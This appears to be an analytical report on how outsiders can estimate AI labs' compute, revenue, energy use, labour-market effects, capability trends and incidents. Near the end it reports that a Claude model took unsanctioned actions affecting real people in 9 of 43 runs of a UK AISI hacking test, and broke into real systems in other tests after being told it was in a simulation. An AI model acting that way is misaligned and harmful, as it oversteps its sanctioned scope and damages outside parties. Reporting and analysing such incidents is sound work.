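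Even a filing can leave the number of processors ambiguous. Nvidia's name "GB200" can refer to a unit with two processors, which would double the number in the first batch. SpaceX reported about 210 megawatts for that batch, or 1.9 kilowatts per GB200, which is about right for one processor and too little for two. Epoch AI estimates that the servers at the whole site use 830 megawatts and adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, for a total of 946 megawatts. Its separate estimates are a little lower, at about 850 megawatts based on the cooling equipment and 900 based on the power equipment.

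Horinger therefore has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, or between 3 and 13 percent if we use the ends of the Horinger interval and treat the Colossus figure as exact. Even at the top of the interval, Colossus 2 is almost eight times as large, so outsiders can conclude that it is at least five times as large, though they can't tell whether Horinger has more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. The comparison covers only one Chinese site, so it is of little use for estimating China's total.

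These estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on November 6, ranks an Amazon site used by Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first with 1,037 megawatts and Colossus 2 second with 946. Epoch AI's *Data centers*, which is undated, ranks Colossus 2 first with 1,246 megawatts. If Colossus 2 has grown that much and uses similar chips, Horinger's share falls to about 5.5 percent. A question about the world's largest data center should specify which page to use, when to read it, and whether to compare power or computing capacity, since New Carlisle can lead on power while Colossus 2 leads on computing.

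Epoch AI also publishes a cost for each site, $6.4 billion for Horinger and $35.8 billion for Colossus 2. It calculates these costs by multiplying IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, whatever chips the site uses, so they can't confirm the power estimates or the spending a company reports to investors.

### What the computers are doing

A satellite image can show that a data center is running, but not whether its computers are training a model, answering customers or running researchers' experiments, because all three produce heat. The data center's owner may also not be the one using it. SpaceX's AI business shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor, which makes coding software, and how tenants divide a site is often secret.

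National or global totals reveal even less about a particular lab. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Outsiders depend mainly on disclosure to learn how a lab divides its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's own allocation, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

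Anthropic has also corrected public estimates of its training compute. In the December 2026 post that included its pretraining loss curve, Kaplan wrote that these estimates had typically been too high, and that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

Outsiders had misjudged a model's training compute before. In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a writer whom Anthropic had contacted to correct a figure of 10²⁶ floating-point operations for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic said the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

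Several reasonable-looking assumptions would lead to overestimates. One is that a lab trains its newest model on all the chips it can use, when much of its computing power may go to serving customers or running experiments. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves a third of that during training, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 H100s about two and a half weeks, or Colossus 2 about 38 hours. Someone who assumed that the lab used all of Colossus 2 for three months would estimate 5.7 × 10²⁷ operations, 57 times the actual number.

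Extending an old trend can also produce wrong estimates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that training compute for the most notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. A forecaster who started with a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations in early 2025 would expect its successor a year later to pass 10²⁶. That may be right for the industry's largest models but wrong for a lab that improves its methods faster than it increases its training compute.

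Estimates of computing power based on a model's abilities also become outdated as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, an estimate that used the relationship between computing and ability from two years earlier would be nine times too high. This is a plausible source of error for Claude, since Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. Estimates of a model's size based on its price can also be wrong, because the price includes the lab's markup.

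After pretraining, a model trains further by practicing solving problems. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimated that this "reasoning training" took less than 10 percent as much computing for OpenAI's o1 as pretraining had for GPT-4o, but that the amount had been growing about tenfold every three to five months. At tenfold every four months, 10 percent of the pretraining compute would become 100 times the pretraining compute after a year. No lab could keep that up for long, so an outsider who extended the trend would soon be badly wrong. The limit of 10²⁶ includes this later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification on Twitter.

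Anthropic's statement rules out the highest estimates for most of its 2026 models, but it doesn't give a figure for any of them, so outsiders can't use it to fill in the missing values in a table of training runs. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the largest Claude models could still have used more.

Outsiders can't check the statement either. A company has some reason to exaggerate its efficiency, but this admission could also hurt Anthropic. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information was a competitive disadvantage, and that he supported a lower legal threshold that could affect Anthropic more than most developers.

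### OpenAI's $20 billion revision

Revenue is easier for a lab to measure than the effect of its algorithms, but a private company doesn't normally have to publish it. In September 2026, many news organizations reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $70 billion. In October, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the figure was closer to $50 billion. The two figures differed because, according to Axios's sources, the higher one counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

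Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an OpenAI model, and the cloud company keeps $60 and passes $40 to OpenAI. OpenAI could count the whole $100 (gross revenue) or only its $40 (net revenue). Under US accounting rules, the choice depends mainly on whether OpenAI or the cloud company controls the service before the customer gets it.

The $20 billion difference between OpenAI's $70 billion gross and $50 billion net revenue is the part of their sales that partners keep. If partners keep half of each sale, they sell $40 billion a year and OpenAI earns $30 billion directly. If they keep 80 percent, they sell $25 billion and OpenAI earns $45 billion directly. Gross and net revenue are the same in both cases, so knowing both totals doesn't show how much OpenAI depends on its partners.

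A forecasting question written in summer 2026 might have asked whether OpenAI's annualized revenue would pass $60 billion by the end of September, according to credible news reports. Someone resolving it at the end of September would have answered yes, but someone resolving it at the end of October would probably have answered no. A forecaster could have predicted OpenAI's sales perfectly and still been marked wrong, because the question didn't specify gross or net revenue.

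The question should state whether it means gross or net revenue, and how it will be resolved if a later report corrects the first one. It should also define "annualized", which usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Gross revenue is better for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, because Anthropic reports gross revenue. Comparing OpenAI's net figure of $50 billion with Anthropic's gross figure would make OpenAI look smaller than it is.

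Quarterly results offer a rough check on annualized revenue figures. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026). Annualized revenue of $70 billion would mean $5.8 billion in September and an average of only $2.1 billion in July and August, so revenue would have had to almost triple in a month. Annualized revenue of $50 billion would mean $4.2 billion in September and an average of $2.9 billion in the other two months, which is much more believable if the quarterly figure is net. But the quarterly figure came out only in November, after Axios had reported the correction.

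OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune covered in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI described its revenue as "rapidly growing". Both could be true if OpenAI meant growth over the past year and the Journal meant the past two months.

If OpenAI sold shares on a US stock exchange, it would have to publish audited accounts, explain how it counts partner sales and report its revenue every quarter. A question-writer could then replace the $60 billion threshold with $15 billion in a quarter and name the company's filing as the source. The filing might also include information about chips and electricity, as SpaceX's did.

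If a lab listed its shares, outsiders still couldn't answer every question about its revenue. Quarterly reports come out weeks after the quarter ends and needn't include an annualized figure. A company may combine products that outsiders want to see separately, as Amazon does with warehouses and data centers. Two listed labs could still count partner sales differently if their contracts differ, though readers could see why.

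### Electricity and emissions per use

To estimate the electricity behind one chatbot answer, an outsider has to combine several things that labs rarely publish. The calculation itself is simple:

> electricity per answer = server power × time per answer × building overhead ÷ answers produced at once

A server that draws 10 kilowatts and takes 10 seconds to produce an answer uses about 28 watt-hours in that time. If it handles 50 requests at once, each request uses about 0.56 watt-hours. Multiplying by 1.4 to account for cooling and other building systems raises this to about 0.78 watt-hours.

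The result could easily be too high. Google's data centers averaged an overhead of only 1.09 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the provider had a similar overhead and also handled 150 requests at once, the true figure would be 0.20 watt-hours, about a quarter of the estimate. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* warns about this kind of overestimate.

Starting from a whole site's power doesn't avoid this problem. Colossus 2's 946 megawatts is the most its computing equipment can use, not its average use. Dividing that figure by the number of answers would also count any energy used for training and research at the site as energy used to answer chatbot users.

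Estimates can also be too low. An estimate based on a short chat will miss most of the electricity used by an agent that works for hours. A question about "energy per use" should therefore specify the task, the model and whether the figure includes training.

Emissions also depend on where the electricity comes from. An estimate based on the local grid's average can be badly wrong for a site such as Colossus 2, which has its own gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. Outsiders can use air-quality permits to help identify such equipment, but they would still need to know how many answers a site produces to calculate its emissions per answer.

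## Testing for effects on jobs and productivity

To test whether AI is taking people's jobs, researchers usually score each occupation on its exposure to AI, then compare employment, hiring or pay in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, made this comparison for workers aged 22 to 25. In the two most exposed fifths of occupations, employment in this age group fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10 percent. For every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there were 89 in the exposed jobs and 110 in the others at the end:

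> 1 − (89 ÷ 110) = 0.19

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. For AI to have caused that whole gap, employment in the two groups would have had to grow at the same rate without it. Other changes around the same time, such as in interest rates or remote work, would have to have hit the exposed jobs no harder than the rest. The exposure scores would also have to match where people really use AI.

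The comparison also assumes that AI hasn't affected the less exposed jobs. If each group would have had 100 workers without AI, but 10 people who would have become programmers become electricians instead, the groups end up with 90 and 110 workers. That is a gap of 18 percent, though nobody is out of work. Workers switching to less exposed jobs probably isn't the main explanation here, because those jobs grew by 5 to 16 percent in every age group, with no sign of extra growth among the young.

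The exposure scores are unreliable. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, a 2026 comparison of seven exposure measures, found that they differ markedly because researchers made different assumptions. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) cite an estimate that AI could do 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but that Claude's records show meaningful use for only 33 percent. Random errors in the scores would usually make the difference in outcomes between more and less exposed jobs look too small, while errors related to education or remote work could make it look too big.

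### What the payroll records show

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records from ADP, whose client firms employ over 26 million Americans. They followed a fixed set of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent after ChatGPT's release, and by 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Experienced workers had no gap like the one among young workers. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but didn't lose young workers from those jobs any faster. Base pay hardly changed, though the records leave out bonuses and stock awards.

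The 19 percent figure is the simple comparison above, while the declines of 13 and then 16 percent in earlier versions of the study came from a regression that adjusted for what was happening at each firm, so the new figure isn't directly comparable with the older ones. By the simple measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and grew by four points over the next 11 months. The researchers post monthly updates on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which could be the source for a forecasting question that specifies the measure. Outsiders can't rerun the analysis, because the payroll records are private.

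The researchers also tested other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table shows how much less employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Difference in growth | Approximate 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
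| Nothing | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education halves the difference. This may be because the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared, which would reduce hiring in graduate jobs even without AI. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. With all three adjustments, the interval includes both zero and the full 18 points, so these data can't show which explanation is right.

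### Why researchers needed payroll firms

The government's Current Population Survey is public, monthly and nationally representative, but Goldschlag warns against using it to study groups as narrow as programmers aged 22 to 25.

The survey covers about 65,000 households. Assume that each has 1.2 workers, close to the national average, and that everyone answers. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, report that programmers and software developers made up 1.66 percent of employment in 2022. If 8 percent of them are aged 22 to 25, which is a guess based on that group's share of all workers, the survey reaches:

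> 65,000 × 1.2 × 0.0166 × 0.08 = about 104 people

A count of 104 people varies by about 10, or 10 percent, by chance. When we compare two such counts, the chance variation is about 14 percent, so employment would have to change by roughly 27 percent to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 95 percent level.

Combining a year of surveys yields only about 3.4 times as many households as a single month, because each household takes part for four months and returns for another four after an eight-month break. If a third of households don't answer, the smallest detectable change between two years is about 18 percent, so a 19 percent fall would be barely detectable. Applying the same shares to ADP's roughly 4 million workers would give more than 5,000 young programmers and developers, enough to detect a change of about 4 percent.

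The public survey is more useful for broader groups. On the same assumptions, it covers about 6,200 workers aged 22 to 25 across all occupations, which should be enough to detect a 19 percent gap between the more and less exposed halves. Goldschlag cites studies that used this survey to look at exposed workers in general. Some found little difference in employment, while others found lower employment and shorter hours.

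A large payroll sample can still be unrepresentative. ADP's clients tend to be larger than other firms and have more workers in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 in the survey, with an interval that included zero. The results were close for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points, and differed mainly for education, health and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference, since the survey gap rises to about 5 points without the weights. I trust the decline in white-collar industries but wouldn't apply the 19 percent to the whole country.

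Another public source supports the direction of the result. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state. The data come from official records that link workers to employers, and anyone can use the published tables. But the tables classify people by industry, so they group a bank's programmers with its security guards.

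### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

If AI caused the decline, exposed jobs shouldn't have weakened before people had the tools. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) tested this with monthly unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to 2025. It estimated the risk that a worker in each broad occupation would be claiming benefits. The risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and leveled off afterward.

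The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which could explain the timing. Frank and colleagues found what appeared to be a large negative effect on exposed jobs after ChatGPT's release, but it was no longer statistically significant once they included interest rates in their model.

Graduates who never found a first job usually can't claim unemployment benefits, so data on claims mostly miss them. The team therefore also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the difference appeared before late 2022. This result is a more direct challenge to the payroll study than the claims data because it concerns hiring.

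AI could still have contributed to the decline later, even though the decline started early. In the payroll records, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic. By November 2022 it had returned to about its old level, and it then fell by another 17 points. If firms had only been correcting for excessive hiring during the pandemic, the fall should have stopped near the old level. The gap also kept widening after interest rates stopped rising and began to fall. Tucker estimates that interest rate shocks could account for up to a quarter of the decline in young people's employment through mid-2025. AI could explain some of the rest, but so could remote work and disrupted schooling.

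The choice of November 2022 is questionable. Frank and colleagues point out that AI models improved gradually and that employers may act on what they expect AI to do. A firm could have cut its graduate intake in 2023 because its managers had read about ChatGPT, even if nobody there used it. Another might have changed nothing until AI agents improved in 2025. A before-and-after comparison uses the same date for both firms.

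Slower growth can also be mistaken for job losses. Employment in coding-intensive occupations has still grown since ChatGPT's release, but Crane and Soto found that its growth has been about 3 percentage points a year slower, after allowing for slowdowns in the industries that employ coders.

### Remote work or AI?

Remote work spread through many of the same occupations shortly before AI did. Remote work could hurt beginners in particular, because managers find it harder to supervise and teach people they rarely see. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tested this with 243 million new hires from online résumés and 407 million job postings in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia.

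Researchers compared occupations with high and low exposure to AI, then did the same for remote work. In separate models, high exposure to either one was associated with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they put both in the same model, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

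The two are hard to separate because their exposure scores have a rank correlation of 0.77. If we treat that as an ordinary correlation, including both scores in one regression makes the standard error of each estimate about 1.6 times as large. Hundreds of millions of records don't solve this, because the scores differ only between occupations, of which there are only several hundred. Lambert and Schindler also ran a test using firms and regions that had actually advertised remote jobs, and again found a decline in junior hiring.

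Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to ADP's records and found that AI exposure still predicted a lower junior share after they adjusted for remote work. They defined junior workers by age, while Lambert and Schindler's comparable result used a seniority score for each role. A 40-year-old starting a new career could therefore count as senior in the first study and junior in the second. Someone with access to both private datasets could apply the same definition to each and find out how much the difference matters.

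The junior share of hires also doesn't show how many juniors firms hired. If a firm goes from hiring 40 juniors among 100 new employees to 40 among 110, the junior share falls from 40 to 36 percent even though the firm hired the same number of juniors.

Other studies also point to remote work. A calculation in Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, suggests that remote work explains 64 percent of the rise in unemployment among young graduates between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in remote-work occupations but no consistent harm in AI-exposed ones. Higher Ed Dive describes a study by Rodgers and Kassens that instead links about a third of the rise in unemployment among people aged 18 to 24 to demand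 for AI skills. We can't add the two shares together, because they cover different groups and the same job loss could count toward both.

The two causes may also work together. David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic split junior jobs into routine computer tasks that people could do from anywhere, which made those tasks easier to hand to AI. If so, adjusting for remote work would hide some of AI's effect.

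### The whole labor market

Yale's Budget Lab tracks how the mix of occupations changes. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the share of people in vulnerable occupations should fall unusually fast. Over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix was broadly stable, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that a 2026 update reached much the same conclusion.

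A stable occupational mix is good evidence against mass displacement but weak evidence about young workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them were in exposed jobs in November 2022. A 19 percent shortfall among those in exposed jobs is only about 1 percent of all employment, spread across many occupations, so the mix could look stable even if the payroll study is right.

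International evidence is mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors*, a November 2026 paper, cites a study of 110 economies in which job postings fell more for occupations exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release, but postings for junior jobs didn't fall significantly more than those for senior ones. Job postings are an imperfect measure of hiring, because AI makes it easier to write advertisements for jobs a firm may never fill.

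In their review for the Federal Reserve, Carollo and colleagues describe the labor market effects as small and somewhat mixed. They see some evidence of an effect on early-career workers and expect most of the transition to come later. That seems a fair reading of these studies.

### Asking firms what AI did

Researchers can also survey firms. Goldschlag reports that more than 95 percent of firms in the Census Bureau's AI supplement said AI hadn't affected their employment, and the rest were split about evenly between increases and decreases. American executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues also reported little effect so far. But they expected AI to raise productivity by 2.25 percent and cut headcount by 1.2 percent over the next three years, according to the Atlanta Fed's *How much firms spending on AI and what will happen to headcounts* (2026).

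Firms' own reports of AI's effects are most useful when AI is new. A manager who buys a translation tool in March and ends a translator's contract in April knows whether the tool was the reason. Two years later, the same firm may have merged departments, replaced its other software and entered new markets. The manager would have to guess how many people the firm would employ without the tool. Goldschlag expects self-reported effects to become less reliable for this reason.

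Surveys can miss some of AI's effects because respondents don't know about them. If a translation agency loses customers to chatbots, its owner can truthfully report that the firm doesn't use AI and laid people off because orders fell. Executives can also exaggerate AI's role. Frank and colleagues note the suspicion that some engage in "AI washing", blaming AI for layoffs they made to cut costs.

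### From faster work to more output

AI speeds up some tasks. Kharazian and colleagues cite research in which customer-service agents at one firm used an AI assistant and resolved 14 percent more problems. They also cite an experiment in which people using AI finished professional writing tasks in 40 percent less time. But speeding up a task doesn't necessarily lead to more finished products.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release would involve about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3). Programmers might be putting more into each release, or the extra code might be waiting for review and testing. Downloads didn't rise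 to match either, so even the 30 percent may overstate the gain to users.

Effects on the whole economy are even harder to identify. Carollo and colleagues find that US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but that most of the increase probably comes from factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Bick and colleagues estimate that generative AI saved 1.4 percent of work hours in late 2024. If workers had turned all of that time into output, it would have added roughly 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the two years after ChatGPT's release. That would be a large gain, but ordinary changes in growth could easily hide it.

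### What the labs' records would add

In exposure studies, researchers have to guess whether people use AI from their occupations. A lab's customer records would show when a firm started using its models, how heavily and for which tasks. Researchers could link these records to payrolls and compare firms that employ similar people but use AI differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't do this because ADP's records don't identify the firms. They compared states instead, and found the sharpest employment declines for young workers in exposed occupations where people used Claude most. Those states may also have more technology firms and remote workers, which could explain the difference.

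Outsiders can already make part of this comparison with payment records. Kharazian and colleagues linked AI spending by Ramp's customers to online employment profiles for 21,559 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months, and compared it with firms that adopted later. Over two years, headcount at the third of adopters that spent the most per employee grew by about 10 percent relative to later adopters, and entry-level headcount grew by 12 percent. There was no detectable change at adopters that spent less per employee.

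These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that firms generally cut junior staff when they start using AI. But they don't establish that AI created the jobs. A startup that raises money in June might buy AI tools in July and hire 20 people in August because it has the money for both. Comparing it with firms that adopt AI later helps only if both would have grown at the same rate without AI. Some of the growth may also have come from taking business away from competitors.

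*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), another study of Ramp's customers, looked at spending on online freelancers. According to Kharazian and colleagues, for each dollar less that firms spent on freelancers, they spent about three cents more on AI. AI may have done the same work for 3 percent of the price, or firms may have cut most of the freelance spending for other reasons. Payment records can't distinguish these explanations, but a lab's records of the tasks firms gave its AI could help.

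Danish researchers have linked surveys of AI use to official employment records. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Humlum and Vestergaard found early-career declines similar to the American ones, but no strong link between these declines and whether a firm had adopted AI. Detailed usage records would improve this test by separating light users from heavy ones.

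If several labs took part, linked records could help with some disputes more than others.

| Dispute | What linked records could show |
| --- | --- |
| Do workers in "exposed" jobs really use more AI? | Yes or no, at least for use through company accounts |
| Did a firm cut junior hiring before it used AI? | The order of events, but not whether managers acted on expectations |
| Does remote work or AI better predict the decline? | A much clearer answer, if researchers also knew each firm's remote-work policy |
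| Did AI cause the decline? | Not by themselves, because firms choose whether to use AI |
| Did firms without AI lose jobs to competitors that use it? | Which firms shrank, but not why |

To measure AI's effect on hiring, a lab could offer discounts to randomly chosen firms. Suppose adoption ends up 20 percentage points higher among firms that get the offer, and they hire 1 percent fewer young people than the others. If the discount affected hiring only through AI use, adopting AI would have reduced hiring of young people by about 5 percent (1 ÷ 0.20) at the firms that adopted it because of the discount. Hiring varies so much that the lab would need thousands of firms to detect a 1 percent difference, and the experiment would still miss most of the jobs gained or lost at the competitors of participating firms.

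## Checking safety claims, incidents and unreleased models

Outsiders need a lab's help to find out which firms use its models heavily, but anyone with an account can test what a released model can do. Many safety claims are about other things, such as how often people misuse a model, whether it has caused harm, and what a lab does with models that only its staff can use.

### Testing released models

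METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how long a task a model can handle. METR estimates how long each task in a large set, mostly software tasks, takes a skilled person. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One way to write the curve is:

> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

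Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. If b is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon has an 80 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person 6.75 hours, because 6.75 ÷ 27 is 0.25 and 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) is 0.8.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from November 2026, used new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon for a public model was 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27 hours refer to a person's working time, and the model may need much more or much less.

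The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts at a task as exact, even when it has only a few attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a LessWrong contributor, reran the analysis without that assumption. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. An error that changes every task's time by the same proportion hardly affects the trend, because it shifts all the models' horizons together.

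The trend could still be wrong if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data. Task difficulty can also rise unevenly while the time horizon doubles steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

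Models do worse where success is harder to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, the best recent models had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios don't show that METR made a mistake, because the inferred horizons aren't METR's own measurements and the tasks differ. But they are a good reason not to assume that someone can hand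 over 27 hours of office work to a model with a 27-hour horizon.

METR's figures are convenient for forecasting as long as the question is about METR's tests. One such question is whether METR will report a public model with a horizon above 100 hours by the end of June 2027. Going from 27 to 100 hours takes about 1.9 doublings, or 6.8 months at the current pace, so the trend would reach 100 hours in mid-June, close enough to the deadline to leave the answer uncertain. The question would need a rule for delays, because METR has limited capacity and may test a model long after its release or not at all.

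These results don't include models that labs haven't released. If a lab's best internal model were three months ahead of the public ones and on the same trend, its horizon would be about 48 hours, or about 86 hours with a six-month lead. Outsiders don't know the size of the lead or whether the trend applies, so the calculation shows only how much a few months could matter.

Even outside testers with early access have to rely more on what the lab tells them as models outgrow the available tests. Before Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did so well that the tests couldn't set an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on earlier trends and a small amount of extra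 information from Anthropic.

### Counting incidents

Outsiders can use public databases to study harm that has already happened. Anyone can submit a news report to the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project. Its editors check the report and group coverage of the same event under one entry. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find and group news stories about AI incidents.

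Both methods depend on somebody noticing the harm, connecting it with AI and getting it into the news. A chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice may never be recorded, while one strange conversation with a celebrity could produce an entry within a day. The number of entries can also rise because journalists have become more interested in AI.

Even a complete count of incidents wouldn't show how often they occur relative to use. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, about 56 percent more than for 2023. Chatterji and colleagues' figures imply that daily ChatGPT messages rose from about 450 million in June 2024 to 2.65 billion a year later, nearly six times as many. If incidents involving ChatGPT had risen by 56 percent over that year, the number per message would have fallen by almost three-quarters.

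Dividing incidents by messages gives a suitable rate only for chatbots. Driverless cars need a rate per mile driven, and it's unclear what the right divisor is for faked videos. A database that mixes all three has no single incident rate, so a question based on one should ask about the number of entries and specify when they will be counted, because editors add old incidents later.

Testers can calculate incident rates because they know how many times they ran the model. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported an incident from its own tests of Mythos 5. The institute had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*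 (2026).

That is 21 percent of runs, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 11 to 35 percent if we treat the runs as independent. The rate is alarming, but it comes from a hacking exercise with the usual cyber safeguards switched off, so it can't be used as the rate for customers asking Claude to debug a website.

How rare serious incidents appear depends on the total they are compared with, as Anthropic's search of its own records shows. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Because of a setup error, Claude had access to the open internet but had been told it was in a simulation. A fourth case was later found in transcripts the scan had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes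 a subsequent, wider search of about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that software flagged and found no other cases as serious.

Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts came from settings where such a break-in was unlikely or impossible. The most useful total would be the number of hacking tests that had an accidental internet connection.

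The wider scan found all four known cases again, which is some evidence that it worked. But a scan that catches only half of such cases would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the scan might be worse at finding unfamiliar cases.

### Influence campaigns and software flaws

Labs also look for misuse among their customers. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes its findings. The Russian operators ran a front research center in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread so far that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished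 nearly 100 articles under their names.

When OpenAI reports a propaganda campaign, outsiders can look for the articles and read any denials. They can't see the prompts or account details that led OpenAI to link the articles to particular operators. They also can't tell how many campaigns OpenAI missed, such as those run by groups that use an open-weight model on their own computers and have no ChatGPT account to ban. If OpenAI reported twice as many campaigns next year, the cause could be more propaganda, more investigators or a decision to publish smaller cases.

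Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws found by AI is easier to check, because anyone can count its entries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

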